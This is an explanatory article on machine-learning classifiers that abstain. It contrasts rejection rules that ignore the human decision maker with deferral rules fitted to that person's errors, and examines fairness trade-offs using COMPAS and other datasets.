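# Rejecting versus deferring: classifiers that abstain with and without regard to the human who decides next

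## What is the difference between rejecting and deferring?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour, or honest and fraudulent purchases. Most classifiers answer every time, but some can abstain, giving no answer and handing the case to someone else, usually a person. Researchers have studied abstaining since the 1950s, and for most of that time they asked when the classifier's answer was too unreliable to use. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) also asked whether the person who receives the case would do better than the classifier.

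Madras and colleagues illustrate the point in the longer version of their 2018 paper with a classifier that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. When it abstains, a doctor can run further tests and decide. The classifier does badly on melanomas that lack the usual dark pigment, so it passes a patient to the doctor whenever the case might be one of these. But suppose the doctor is even worse at spotting them. If, to use invented numbers, the classifier would get 30 out of 100 such patients wrong and the doctor 40, passing them all on causes ten extra mistakes, some of them missed cancers.

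A classifier that *rejects* passes these patients to the human anyway, because its rule depends only on how unreliable the classifier is. A classifier that *defers* decides these cases itself, because it makes 30 mistakes in 100 and the human would make 40.

The doctor may know some illnesses very well. A deferring classifier should then pass on even some cases where its own answer is fairly reliable, because the doctor's is more reliable. The doctor may also err more with some patients than with others. If the doctor's decisions are biased against one group of people, Madras and colleagues think a less biased classifier should probably keep more of that group's cases for itself.

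### Two stages, one final decision

The distinction between rejecting and deferring assumes a system with two stages. In the first stage, a classifier looks at a case and outputs yes, no, or "pass". A yes or no is final. If the classifier passes, a decision maker makes the final decision in the second stage. The system consists of both the classifier and the decision maker, so it decides every case even though the classifier does not. This differs from the more familiar arrangement, where a program advises a human on each case and the human always decides.

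A classifier's coverage is the share of cases it decides itself, and its abstention rate is the share it doesn't. Suppose a hospital uses one on 1,000 patients. The classifier decides 800 cases and gets 40 wrong, and the doctor decides the other 200 and gets 80 wrong. Coverage is 80%. The classifier's error rate on the cases it kept is 5%, but the error rate of the whole system is 12%. Whether 12% is a good result depends on how many of the doctor's 200 cases the classifier would have gotten wrong, which its error rate on the other 800 doesn't show.

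It can make sense to hand cases to a human who errs this much, partly because hard cases are hard for everyone. The doctor made 80 mistakes, but the classifier might have made 100 on the same cases. The decision maker may also have side information, meaning facts the classifier isn't given. Madras and colleagues mention a judge with detailed information on repeat offenders and a doctor who can order complex tests. Side information can make a decision maker much better on some cases and no better on others, which is one reason an overall error rate is a poor guide to who should decide which cases.

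### Scores, errors and groups

Most classifiers first produce a score, an estimate of the probability that the answer is yes, and a later step turns the score into a decision. A score is calibrated if it matches frequencies, so that 70% of the cases that score 0.7 turn out to be yes. Calibration justifies reading a score near 0.5 as "this could go either way". But it concerns only the classifier, so even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5 for a mole doesn't indicate whether the doctor would diagnose that mole correctly.

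A classifier can make two kinds of error, and the difference usually matters. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly calls positive, such as the share of healthy patients it flags for cancer. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it wrongly calls negative, such as the share of cancers it misses. The positive predictive value is instead the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of its negative answers that are right.

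Much of the work on abstaining is about fairness between groups, usually defined by race, sex or age. A classifier meets one common requirement, equalized odds, if its false positive rate is the same in every group and so is its false negative rate. Madras and colleagues call any gap in these rates "disparate impact", a term that means something else in American discrimination law.

The standard test case for these measures is COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores American criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. It became widely known in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica also released the data behind the story, which cover people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014 and include their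 later arrests.

The error rates in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* violate equalized odds. The analysis counts any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending and any new arrest within two years as actual reoffending. Of 1,795 black defendants without a new arrest, 805 had a score above low, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was lower for black defendants (28%) than for white defendants (48%). Yet the positive predictive values were close, at 63% and 59%, so a score above low meant roughly the same thing for a defendant of either race. People can therefore disagree about whether the tool is fair, depending on whether they care about error rates or predictive values.

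*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the way ProPublica processed the dataset inflated the share of people who reoffended within two years to 45.1%, compared with a corrected 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates.

The labels in COMPAS also record arrests, which are not the same as crimes, so a classifier's measured accuracy on the dataset depends on what the police did as well as on what defendants did.

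Once a classifier can abstain, each of these rates has two versions. One counts only the cases the classifier decided, and the other, the system error rate, counts all final decisions, including the decision maker's. A classifier can meet equalized odds on the cases it keeps while the system as a whole falls far short of them, if the decision maker treats the groups differently.

### Two statements of the distinction

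Madras and colleagues first distinguished the two in a short 2017 workshop paper, where they called the older approach "learning to punt". They wrote that punting has an absolute aim, to find the cases where the classifier has a low chance of being correct, while deferring has a relative aim, to find the cases where the decision maker's chance of being correct is much higher than the classifier's. In the longer version, they renamed punting "rejection learning" and called the two approaches nonadaptive and adaptive. A nonadaptive classifier abstains by the same rule whoever decides next, while an adaptive one fits its rule to the decision maker, so its developers need examples of the decision maker's past decisions.

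On this account, rejecting is a special case of deferring. The two would be equivalent if the decision maker were equally likely to err on every case, because the classifier would have nothing to adapt to. Real doctors and judges, however, are more likely to err on some cases than on others.

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) summarise the earlier paper in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*. They describe rejecting as "oblivious" to what the next decision maker is like, and deferring as an attempt to make up for that person's biases.

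The two definitions draw almost the same distinction, but they describe deferring differently. Madras and colleagues describe it in terms of who is more likely to be correct, and add fairness as another goal. Canetti and colleagues describe it in terms of bias. If "bias" means any systematic pattern of error, the definitions agree. If it means a difference in the decision maker's errors between groups of people, a rule could be fully adapted to a particular doctor and reduce the total number of mistakes, yet leave the doctor's bias unchanged. The broader reading makes a better definition because one can check whether a rule depends on how the next decision maker errs. Whether such a rule also reduces bias in the narrower sense is then an empirical question.

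A classifier rejects when it chooses which cases to pass without regard to who decides next. This is often described as "passing when unsure", which is usually accurate, but other rules also qualify. A classifier might pass cases that look unlike anything in its training data, and Canetti and colleagues pass some cases with very high or very low scores to even out error rates between groups.

Canetti and colleagues' rule is oblivious to who decides next, but they imagine passing a case to a process that is "hopefully higher quality, even if more expensive", such as further medical tests. They also grant that a judge who decides on bail is prone to errors and biases of various kinds. Ignoring the next stage hardly matters when it consists of medical tests, but it might matter a great deal when it is a judge.

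A practical way to tell rejecting from deferring is to imagine replacing the person who decides next. If a hospital replaced its dermatologist with one who had different strengths, the developers of a deferring classifier would need to refit the rule for which cases it passes to the doctor, using the new doctor's record. The developers of a rejecting classifier would have no reason to change the rule.

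### Why the word "defer" is unreliable

The literature does not use the words this way. Canetti and colleagues say that their paper is only about rejecting, but they call it deferring. Even Madras and colleagues are inconsistent. They open their 2017 paper by using "defer" for any "I don't know", several pages before they give the word its narrower meaning, and in their later experiments they report a "deferral rate" for rejecting models too.

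Since then, "defer" has drifted towards meaning any abstention that passes the case to a human. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, distinguish "confidence-based deferral" from "learning to defer", but more recent medical papers often don't make this distinction. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, test models that read brain scans and state how confident they are. Their "deferral gate" accepts answers whose stated confidence clears a threshold and refers the rest to a clinician. The rule uses no information about the clinician, and the authors note that this is the classical reject option. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) groups rejection and learning to defer together as ways to formalise when a system should abstain or hand off, then uses "deferral" for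 sending uncertain prescriptions to a specialist.

*L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026), where "L2D" stands for learning to defer, is harder to categorize. Its first classifier reads medical text and can pass a sentence to a large language model, so the decision maker here is another program. A small model chooses which sentences to pass, and it is trained to predict whether the first classifier was wrong, regardless of whether the language model was right. The language model's performance matters only at the end, when Kondadadi and Ortega choose the threshold that gives the best combined result. That performance therefore affects how many sentences are passed but not how they are ranked, so by the definitions above this is mostly rejecting.

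The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) groups both approaches under "learning to abstain" and distinguishes them by whether the method assumes a preset penalty for abstaining or adapts to the human. A hospital that sets a high penalty because its doctors are busy, or because they are mediocre on average, is still rejecting by this test, since the penalty is the same for every patient.

Papers on deferring also mix the terms, routinely calling the component that passes cases a "rejector", a term from the older literature. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) do this in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, although they clearly distinguish learning to reject, in which developers fit the rule without access to the expert who will take the passed cases. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) suggest in the introduction to their survey of rejecting, *Machine Learning with a Reject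 Option*, that uncertain cases could be "deferred to a human expert". Some papers do keep to the strict usage. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), for example, describes learning to defer as a setting where the fallback is usually a human expert "whose performance is explicitly modeled".

From here on, *abstain* and *pass* are neutral words for handing a case on without a decision. A classifier *rejects* if its rule for abstaining ignores who decides next, and *defers* if the rule is fitted to how that decision maker errs. Selective classification, selective prediction and the reject option are all names for rejecting. Where a source uses "defer" to mean rejecting, this is noted.

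## How does a classifier reject when it ignores who decides next?

The standard rule for rejecting comes from work on machines that read print. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied how a machine could read magnetic-ink numerals on cheques, where bad printing can make one digit look like another. Chow worked out in 1957 when such a machine should reject a character, and returned to the problem in 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

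### Chow's rule

Chow's rule compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from rejecting. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for a rejection. If the classifier assigns probability *m* to its most probable answer, that answer will be wrong with probability 1 − *m*, which is also the expected loss from giving it. The classifier should therefore reject whenever 1 − *m* is greater than *c*.

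For a yes-or-no question, *m* is either the score or 1 minus the score, whichever is larger. If *c* is 0.2, one error is as bad as five rejections. The classifier then answers yes above 0.8, answers no below 0.2 and rejects everything in between. It rejects a score of 0.7 because the 0.3 chance of error exceeds 0.2. The exact score matters only near the thresholds. Scores of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If *c* is 0.5 or more, the classifier has no reason to reject, because the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time.

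Chow's rule uses the same cost *c* for every case, so it doesn't account for how the decision maker's accuracy varies between cases. Take two patients who both score 0.7, with *c* still at 0.2. Suppose the doctor would misdiagnose 5% of patients like the first and 45% of patients like the second. The rule passes both patients to the doctor, for an expected 0.5 errors. Having the classifier keep the second patient would reduce this to 0.35, but the rule can't treat the two differently because it uses only the score and *c*, which are the same for both.

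A constant penalty for rejecting was probably reasonable for a cheque reader, since a clerk can read almost any smudged digit with about the same effort. It is a much stronger assumption when a doctor or a judge decides next. In the training objectives that Madras and colleagues compare, deferring differs from rejecting only in replacing the constant penalty with the decision maker's own loss on each case.

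Chow's rule gives the lowest possible cost when the classifier's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. With correct probabilities, Chow's rule is still the benchmark for newer methods. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), for example, proves that a rule based on the ratio of two probability densities can reproduce optimal rejection for any rejection cost.

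### Learning a separate rule for rejecting

Chow's rule uses the same probabilities to choose an answer and to decide whether to reject. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, instead train a predictor, which gives the answer, together with a separate rejector, which decides whether to use it. Each training case adds 1 to the total loss if the rejector accepts a wrong answer, *c* if it rejects, and 0 if it accepts a right answer.

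A separate rejector helps when the predictor is too simple for its confidence to reliably indicate whether it is right. Suppose a classifier can only answer yes when a blood measurement is above a cut-off and no when it is below. Its confidence is the distance from the cut-off, so a rule based on confidence rejects a band of readings on either side. If the instrument is faulty at very low readings, the true answer there may be as likely to be yes as no. The best cut-off may still be much higher, so the classifier would be highly confident in these cases. No band around the cut-off can reject them without also rejecting the good readings in between, but a separately learned rejector can reject everything below a certain reading. Cortes and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that thresholds on confidence can be too restrictive.

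Training the two functions directly is hard because the loss jumps between 0, *c* and 1, which leaves no slope for an algorithm to follow. Cortes and colleagues instead use a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise and never falls below the true loss. They prove that minimising one of their surrogates leads to the same decisions as Chow's rule, given the right settings and no limits on the choice of the two functions. In their experiments, the method did notably better than the best existing algorithm that rejected by confidence.

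A learned rejector is more flexible, but it still rejects in the sense used here, because its training data contain no information about who decides next. Cortes and colleagues define a cost of rejection that may vary from case to case, then assume for simplicity that it is constant. Chow's 1957 paper also lets the cost depend on which character was printed. A varying cost could therefore account for the decision maker. If developers set the cost of each rejection to the doctor's chance of error on that case, the classifier would be deferring.

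### Fixing coverage instead of a cost

A hospital may not know what *c* should be but still know that its doctors can review 200 scans a day. Selective classification starts from a limit like this. The developers either fix the coverage and minimise the error rate on the cases the classifier keeps, or fix a tolerable error rate and keep as many cases as possible.

The version with a cost and the version with a guaranteed error rate are nearly the same problem. *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error* proves that both have the same class of optimal strategies, which put a threshold on the probability of error. In practice, developers often rank cases by the classifier's confidence and reject the least confident ones until they reach the coverage they want. The doctors' capacity then determines how many cases they receive, but their skills don't affect which ones.

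Researchers usually evaluate such a classifier by plotting its error rate against its coverage, with one point for each threshold. At full coverage, the curve shows the ordinary error rate. If confidence is a good guide to correctness, the error rate falls as coverage falls. Some papers plot accuracy instead, which turns the curve upside down.

The curve leaves out what happens to the rejected cases. In the earlier hospital example, it would show a 5% error rate at 80% coverage whether the doctor got 80 of the 200 rejected cases wrong, for a system error rate of 12%, or only 20, for a system error rate of 6%.

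In 1970, Chow proved that when errors are counted as a share of all cases, including rejected ones, the slope of the curve of error rate against rejection rate equals the threshold at each point. At a threshold of 0.2, the next cases to be rejected each have about a 20% chance of error, so rejecting 100 more removes about 20 errors and discards about 80 correct answers. That is worth doing if the decision maker would make fewer than 20 mistakes on the same 100 cases. As the threshold falls, each further rejection removes fewer errors, so removing the last few can take many rejections.

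Chow also proved that if the probabilities are correct, one can compute the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each threshold, without checking any answers. This is another practical advantage of rejecting, which also needs no record of the decision maker's past decisions.

However, rejecting more cases does not always lower the error rate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* shows that accuracy never falls as the confidence threshold rises if and only if there is no "inversion zone", a band of confidence where answers are more accurate than those above it. This condition nearly restates the result, but developers can check it on held-out data. It failed in the paper's test of film recommendations on ratings from a later period, with the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. Accuracy fell at three points as the threshold rose, which was no better than random abstention.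 Measures that accounted for recency or disagreement between models reduced the number of falls to one or two.

### How rejecting can make a group worse off

A curve for the whole population can hide an inversion zone in one group. Suppose a classifier handles 100 cases from a small group. It is confident about 50 and gets 20 of them right. It is unsure about the other 50 and gets 35 of them right. Its accuracy on the group is 55%, but this falls to 40% if it rejects the cases it is unsure about.

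Overall accuracy could still rise. Suppose there are 900 other people. The classifier is confident about 700 of them and gets 665 right, and it is unsure about the other 200 and gets 130 right. Rejecting the unsure cases raises accuracy over everyone from 85% to 91%, while accuracy in the small group falls by 15 percentage points.

The effect on the final decisions depends on the human. The human never sees the classifier's 30 confident mistakes, so cannot correct them. Of the 50 cases it rejects, the classifier would have got 35 right. If the human gets 40 of them right, the system's accuracy on the group is 60%, slightly better than the classifier alone. If the human gets 30 right, accuracy is 50%, which is worse than without rejection.

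Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, they tested classifiers on five datasets in which a classifier can learn a misleading shortcut. In a collection of celebrity photos, for instance, most of the blond people are women, so a classifier trained to recognise blond hair may learn to look for women and then fail on blond men. They grouped the examples by each combination of true answer and shortcut feature, and called the group with the lowest accuracy before any rejection the "worst group".

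| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not, in celebrity photos | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird, in photos | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung, in chest X-rays | A support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
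| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose more slowly than in other groups |

Jones and colleagues trained standard neural networks to be accurate on average, without information about groups, then rejected the cases where the network gave its answer the lowest probability. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell, and the more confident the classifier was about members of that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, accuracy rose in every group, but unequally. Reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. Measuring confidence by how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off gave similar results.

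Because the groups depend on the true answer, accuracy on blond men is 1 minus the false negative rate for men. A difference in accuracy between blond men and blond women therefore also violates equalized odds on the cases the classifier keeps.

A classifier trained to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays can learn to detect the chest tube used to treat it instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may be undiagnosed. If the classifier confidently calls their scans healthy, it won't reject them, so a doctor who reviews only rejected scans will not see them.

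The study shows what can happen but does not measure how often it does. Jones and colleagues chose datasets where earlier work had found shortcuts, and resampled the X-ray training data so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of cases. The worst groups were also often tiny. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 CelebA training photos showed blond men, and only 56 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds showed waterbirds on land.

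### Why the gap grows

Jones and colleagues explain these results with a quantity they call the margin. A case's margin is the classifier's confidence if its answer is right, and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. Confident mistakes have large negative margins. Rejecting at a threshold *τ* removes every case with a margin between −*τ* and *τ*, so accuracy on the remaining cases depends only on the two tails of the distribution:

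accuracy = (share of cases above *τ*) ÷ (share above *τ* + share below −*τ*)

For symmetric distributions, raising the threshold provably can only raise accuracy or leave it level if accuracy before rejection is at least 50%, and can only lower it or leave it level otherwise. The proof requires left-log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave for values up to the mean. Normal distributions and symmetric mixtures of two normal distributions meet this condition.

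If margins are normally distributed with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 60% before any rejection and 68% after rejecting all cases with margins between −1 and 1. If the mean is −0.25, the same rule lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. So when a classifier is right about most people but wrong about most members of one group, rejecting low-margin cases tends to raise overall accuracy and lower accuracy on that group, as happened on CelebA.

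The theorem doesn't cover every way rejecting can fail. In the example of 100 cases above, accuracy began at 55% and still fell, which is possible because the margins are not symmetric. In the worst groups of Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, accuracy also began above 50%, but the margins had a long tail of confident mistakes, and accuracy rose and then fell as the classifier rejected more cases. Jones and colleagues leave open what produces this kind of curve in general.

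"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" also asks whether rejecting widens accuracy gaps between groups even when it helps every group. It compares each real classifier with a hypothetical one that keeps the same number of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that this is hard to avoid. If the worst group's margins have the same shape as everyone else's but are shifted downwards, and the shape is log-concave (as a normal distribution is), the real classifier can never beat the random one for that group. The larger the accuracy gap before rejection, the harder it is to meet the conditions for beating the random one.

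### Fixing the classifier first

If the problem begins with unequal accuracy at full coverage, one remedy is to reduce that inequality before rejecting any cases. Jones and colleagues tried this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the highest group loss instead of the average loss. Group DRO made accuracy before rejection much more equal across groups. Rejecting cases then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets, about as fast as in the random comparison, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

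This remedy requires developers to know each training case's group, a limit the paper acknowledges. They also have to know which groups to look for. Someone who has never noticed that chest tubes can mislead a classifier won't label X-rays by whether they contain one. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases the classifier kept, so the experiment doesn't show whether the final decisions became more equal. They leave the downsides of abstaining and differences in coverage between groups to future work.

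### Does rejecting make outcomes more equal?

Rejecting a classifier's least certain decisions might reduce inequality between groups if those decisions are also its least fair. Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) tested this idea in *FairlyUncertain*, a benchmark that includes five standard datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as COMPAS. They compared several measures of uncertainty and varied the share of cases the classifier could reject.

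Rejecting uncertain cases reliably reduced errors but had no consistent effect on fairness. The statistical parity gap, the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions, sometimes grew and sometimes shrank, much as it did when the classifier rejected cases at random. The results for equalized odds were similar.

On a task that predicts income from American census data, a standard classifier had an error rate of 22% and a parity gap of 0.18. When it used the best-performing measure of uncertainty to reject cases, it kept 83% of them and its error rate fell to 18%, but the parity gap was 0.19. The gap in equalized odds fell from 0.17 to 0.15, but random rejection also reduced it to 0.15. A method that adjusted the classifier's thresholds to achieve parity cut the parity gap to 0.03 without rejecting anyone, with an error rate of 23%.

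Rosenblatt and Witter chose each abstention rate to minimise a combination of error, parity gap and equalized odds gap, yet rejection brought little or no gain in fairness. Since this test favoured rejection, the result is fairly strong evidence against treating rejection as a fairness measure in itself. It is weaker evidence that rejection does harm, because the people whose cases the classifier decided usually resembled the whole population closely. The largest differences tended to be in characteristics such as sex and marital status. As in Jones and colleagues' study, the figures exclude what a human would have decided about the rejected cases.

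### Which groups get passed on

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended these warnings. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstaining is "far from a neutral fix", because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. It cites earlier research for this claim, so it adds agreement more than new evidence. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) finds only a few studies of how rejecting affects fairness, some of which build a fairness requirement into the training or the rejection rule.

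*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for checking only broad groups, such as men and women, and missing smaller subgroups. Small subgroups supply little data, so a classifier's estimates for their members are uncertain, and a confidence-based rule will reject them more often. The paper proposes deciding such cases consistently with the larger subgroups they belong to. Its classifier abstains only when the evidence is enough to rule out both a uniform yes and a uniform no.

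A small group can therefore suffer from rejection in two opposite ways. The classifier may make wrong predictions about the group's members with high confidence and pass too few of them to the decision maker, as with the blond men in CelebA, or it may have low confidence in its predictions for them and pass on many. Whether passing on more of them helps the group depends on how well the decision maker judges them, which a rule with a constant *c* ignores.

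## Can rejection be made fair without knowing the decision maker?

Developers can build fairness requirements into a rejection rule without knowing anything about who decides next. Canetti and colleagues prove that, by abstaining on some cases, a classifier can meet a combination of fairness requirements on the rest that it normally could not meet if it had to answer every case. The final decisions may still be unfair, because they also include the decision maker's choices on the cases the classifier rejected.

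### Four measures that conflict

The combination has four measures that should be the same in every group: the positive and negative predictive values, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. A judge who reads "high risk" in a file will care about the positive predictive value, the chance that the label is true. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, the chance of getting the label anyway.

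Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that three of these measures are tied together by a group's base rate, *p*, the share of its members for whom the true answer is yes:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

PPV stands for positive predictive value. The equation comes from counting correct and wrong flags. The classifier correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − false negative rate) of the group and makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the share wrongly flagged by 1 − *p*, the share of the group that is actually negative, gives the false positive rate.

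In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova used, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a classifier had a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. ProPublica's way of processing the data inflated the base rates, but the argument holds as long as they differ.

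Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people whose true answer is yes have the same average score in each group, and so do people whose true answer is no. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. A second theorem shows that the closer scores come to meeting all three conditions, the closer the situation must be to one of these two exceptions. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also covers human judgement.

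The near-miss theorem still allows a classifier to approximately meet several fairness criteria at once when the tolerance is generous. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, adjusted classifiers on COMPAS and American census data without letting them abstain. They report approximately meeting equalized odds, predictive parity and statistical parity together, while changing few decisions. Someone who can accept small gaps between groups may therefore not need abstention.

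### Two thresholds for each group

Canetti and colleagues start with scores that are calibrated in each group and look for a fair way to turn them into decisions. Because the scores are calibrated, the positive predictive value is the average score of the people the classifier labels positive, and the negative predictive value is 1 minus the average score of those it labels negative.

Take an invented example with two groups of 100 defendants, scored for their risk of reoffending.

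| Score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 |

Because the scores are calibrated, 59 people in group A and 41 in group B will reoffend. Suppose the classifier labels everyone who scores at least 0.5 as high-risk. Its positive predictive value is 69% in group A and 62% in group B, because a larger share of the people it flags in group A score 0.8. The negative predictive value is 80% in both groups.

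The classifier could close the gap by flagging fewer of the borderline people in group B. If it randomly picks 12 of the 30 who score 0.5 and calls only those high-risk, the positive predictive value is 69% in both groups. Calling the other 18 low-risk would reduce group B's negative predictive value to 72%. Passing them to a judge instead keeps it at 80%, so both predictive values match across the groups.

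Under the two-threshold rule, each group has a lower and an upper threshold, and the classifier answers no below the lower one, yes above the upper one and abstains in between. If a score falls exactly on a threshold, the classifier chooses at random with fixed odds. Canetti and colleagues prove that suitable thresholds always exist if every group has the same set of at least two possible scores. With one threshold per group and no abstention, developers can equalise either predictive value, but in general not both.

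The proof relies on the fact that raising the upper threshold never reduces the positive predictive value, and lowering the lower threshold never reduces the negative predictive value. Developers can therefore choose each group's upper threshold to equalise positive predictive value across groups, and its lower threshold to equalise negative predictive value. If a group's lower threshold ends up above its upper one, developers can move the two apart and then adjust the other groups' thresholds to match.

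Error rates can differ widely between groups even when their predictive values match. In the example, the false positive rate on the cases the classifier keeps is 61% in group A and 20% in group B, while the false negative rates are 7% and 31%.

The rule can also be harsher on one group. It labels as high-risk all 30 people in group A who score 0.5, but only 12 of the 30 in group B, although all 60 are equally likely to reoffend. Group A has so many people at 0.8 that the average score of those flagged stays high even when the classifier flags everyone at 0.5. Similarly, in lending, a privileged group with more high credit scores would get the more lenient threshold, which Canetti and colleagues call "blatantly unfair".

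### Making the score distributions match

Their stronger method equalises all four measures by changing which people the classifier decides on. It abstains at random, with a probability that depends on a person's score and group, until the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in each group. The classifier then applies one rule to everyone who remains, regardless of group.

All four measures match because the people left in the two groups are statistically alike. The classifier chooses at random whom to reject among people with the same score and group, so those left at 0.8 still reoffend 80% of the time and the scores stay calibrated. The two groups now have the same proportion of people at each score, and the same share of those people reoffend. A rule that ignores group therefore makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both.

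This is consistent with the impossibility results. The average of a calibrated score is the base rate, so groups with the same distribution of calibrated scores have the same base rate, which is one of the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues allow. Abstention creates this exception by equalizing the base rates among the people who remain, even when the full groups have different base rates.

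To find the probability of abstaining, let *P*(*s*) be the share of a group with score *s*, and let *T*(*s*) be the share that developers want among those who remain. The classifier should abstain on a person with score *s* with probability

*Q*(*s*) = 1 − (1 − Δ) × *T*(*s*)/*P*(*s*)

Here Δ is the share of the whole group that the classifier passes on, and it equals 1 minus the smallest value of *P*(*s*)/*T*(*s*) across all scores. Abstaining can remove people but not add them, so the score that is scarcest in the group relative to the target limits how many people can stay.

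In the example, the smaller of the two groups' counts at each score is 20, 30 and 20, or 70 in total. Dividing each count by 70 gives the target *T* = 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. For group A, *P*/*T* is 0.7 at the two lower scores and 1.75 at the highest, so Δ is 0.3. The probability of abstaining is 1 − 0.7 × (2/7)/0.5 = 0.6 at a score of 0.8 and 0 at the other scores. The classifier therefore abstains on 30 of the 50 people in group A who score 0.8. By the same calculation, it abstains on 30 of the 50 people in group B who score 0.2.

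Each group has 70 people left, 35 of whom will reoffend. If the classifier labels everyone with a score of 0.5 or more as high-risk, both groups have a positive predictive value of 62%, a negative predictive value of 80%, a false positive rate of 54% and a false negative rate of 11%.

The theorem allows almost any target distribution, as long as it uses only scores that already occur in the group. Taking the smaller share at each score, as above, gives both groups the same abstention rate. Developers can instead use one group's own distribution as the target. The classifier then decides every case in that group and abstains only in the other.

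This kind of fairness can make the classifier less accurate on the cases it keeps. In the example, it keeps all 60 people who score 0.5, the least certain cases, and passes on 60 others whose scores are fairly clear, so its error rate on the cases it keeps rises from 29% to 33%. It would have made 12 mistakes on the 60 people it passes on, so the final decisions become more accurate only if the judge makes fewer than 12. At the same coverage, Chow's rule would have passed on the 60 people who score 0.5, where the classifier makes 30 mistakes.

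### The test on COMPAS

Canetti and colleagues tried both methods on 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data, 3,175 of them black and 2,103 white. COMPAS scores are approximately calibrated for both groups, but the distribution of scores differs considerably between them.

| Method | Measures that match on the cases kept | Share of all decisions passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds per group | Both predictive values, approximately | Under 20% |
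| Matched distributions, abstaining only on black defendants | All four | About 36% |
| Matched distributions, abstaining only on white defendants | All four | About 25% |
| Matched distributions, same abstention rate in both groups | All four | About 25% |

The two-threshold rule needed the fewest abstentions, but it was much stricter for black defendants than for white defendants, as in the invented example. The other three versions apply a single rule to everyone who remains after the abstentions, and they equalise more, but they reduce the classifier's coverage by a quarter or more. Most of their abstentions fell at the two ends of the scale, where the classifier was relatively confident. A court using this method would have judges review many of the clearest cases and leave the borderline ones to the software alone.

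The total also doesn't show who bears the burden. Abstaining only on white defendants meant abstaining on 67% of them. Whether that favours white defendants depends on what happens after an abstention. Canetti and colleagues point out that an abstention may keep a defendant in jail until another hearing, and that a delayed loan may hurt poorer applicants most, even those very likely to repay. An equal abstention rate spreads the delay evenly between groups but not within them. In the invented example, everyone in group B who has to wait has a score of 0.2, so the delay falls on the people least likely to reoffend.

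A high abstention rate can also make fairness look easier to achieve than it is. Rosenblatt and Witter note that a classifier free to abstain on almost everyone can perform perfectly on the few people it does decide. Any claim that a classifier is fair on the cases it decides therefore needs to include the classifier's coverage.

### Lotteries and identical people

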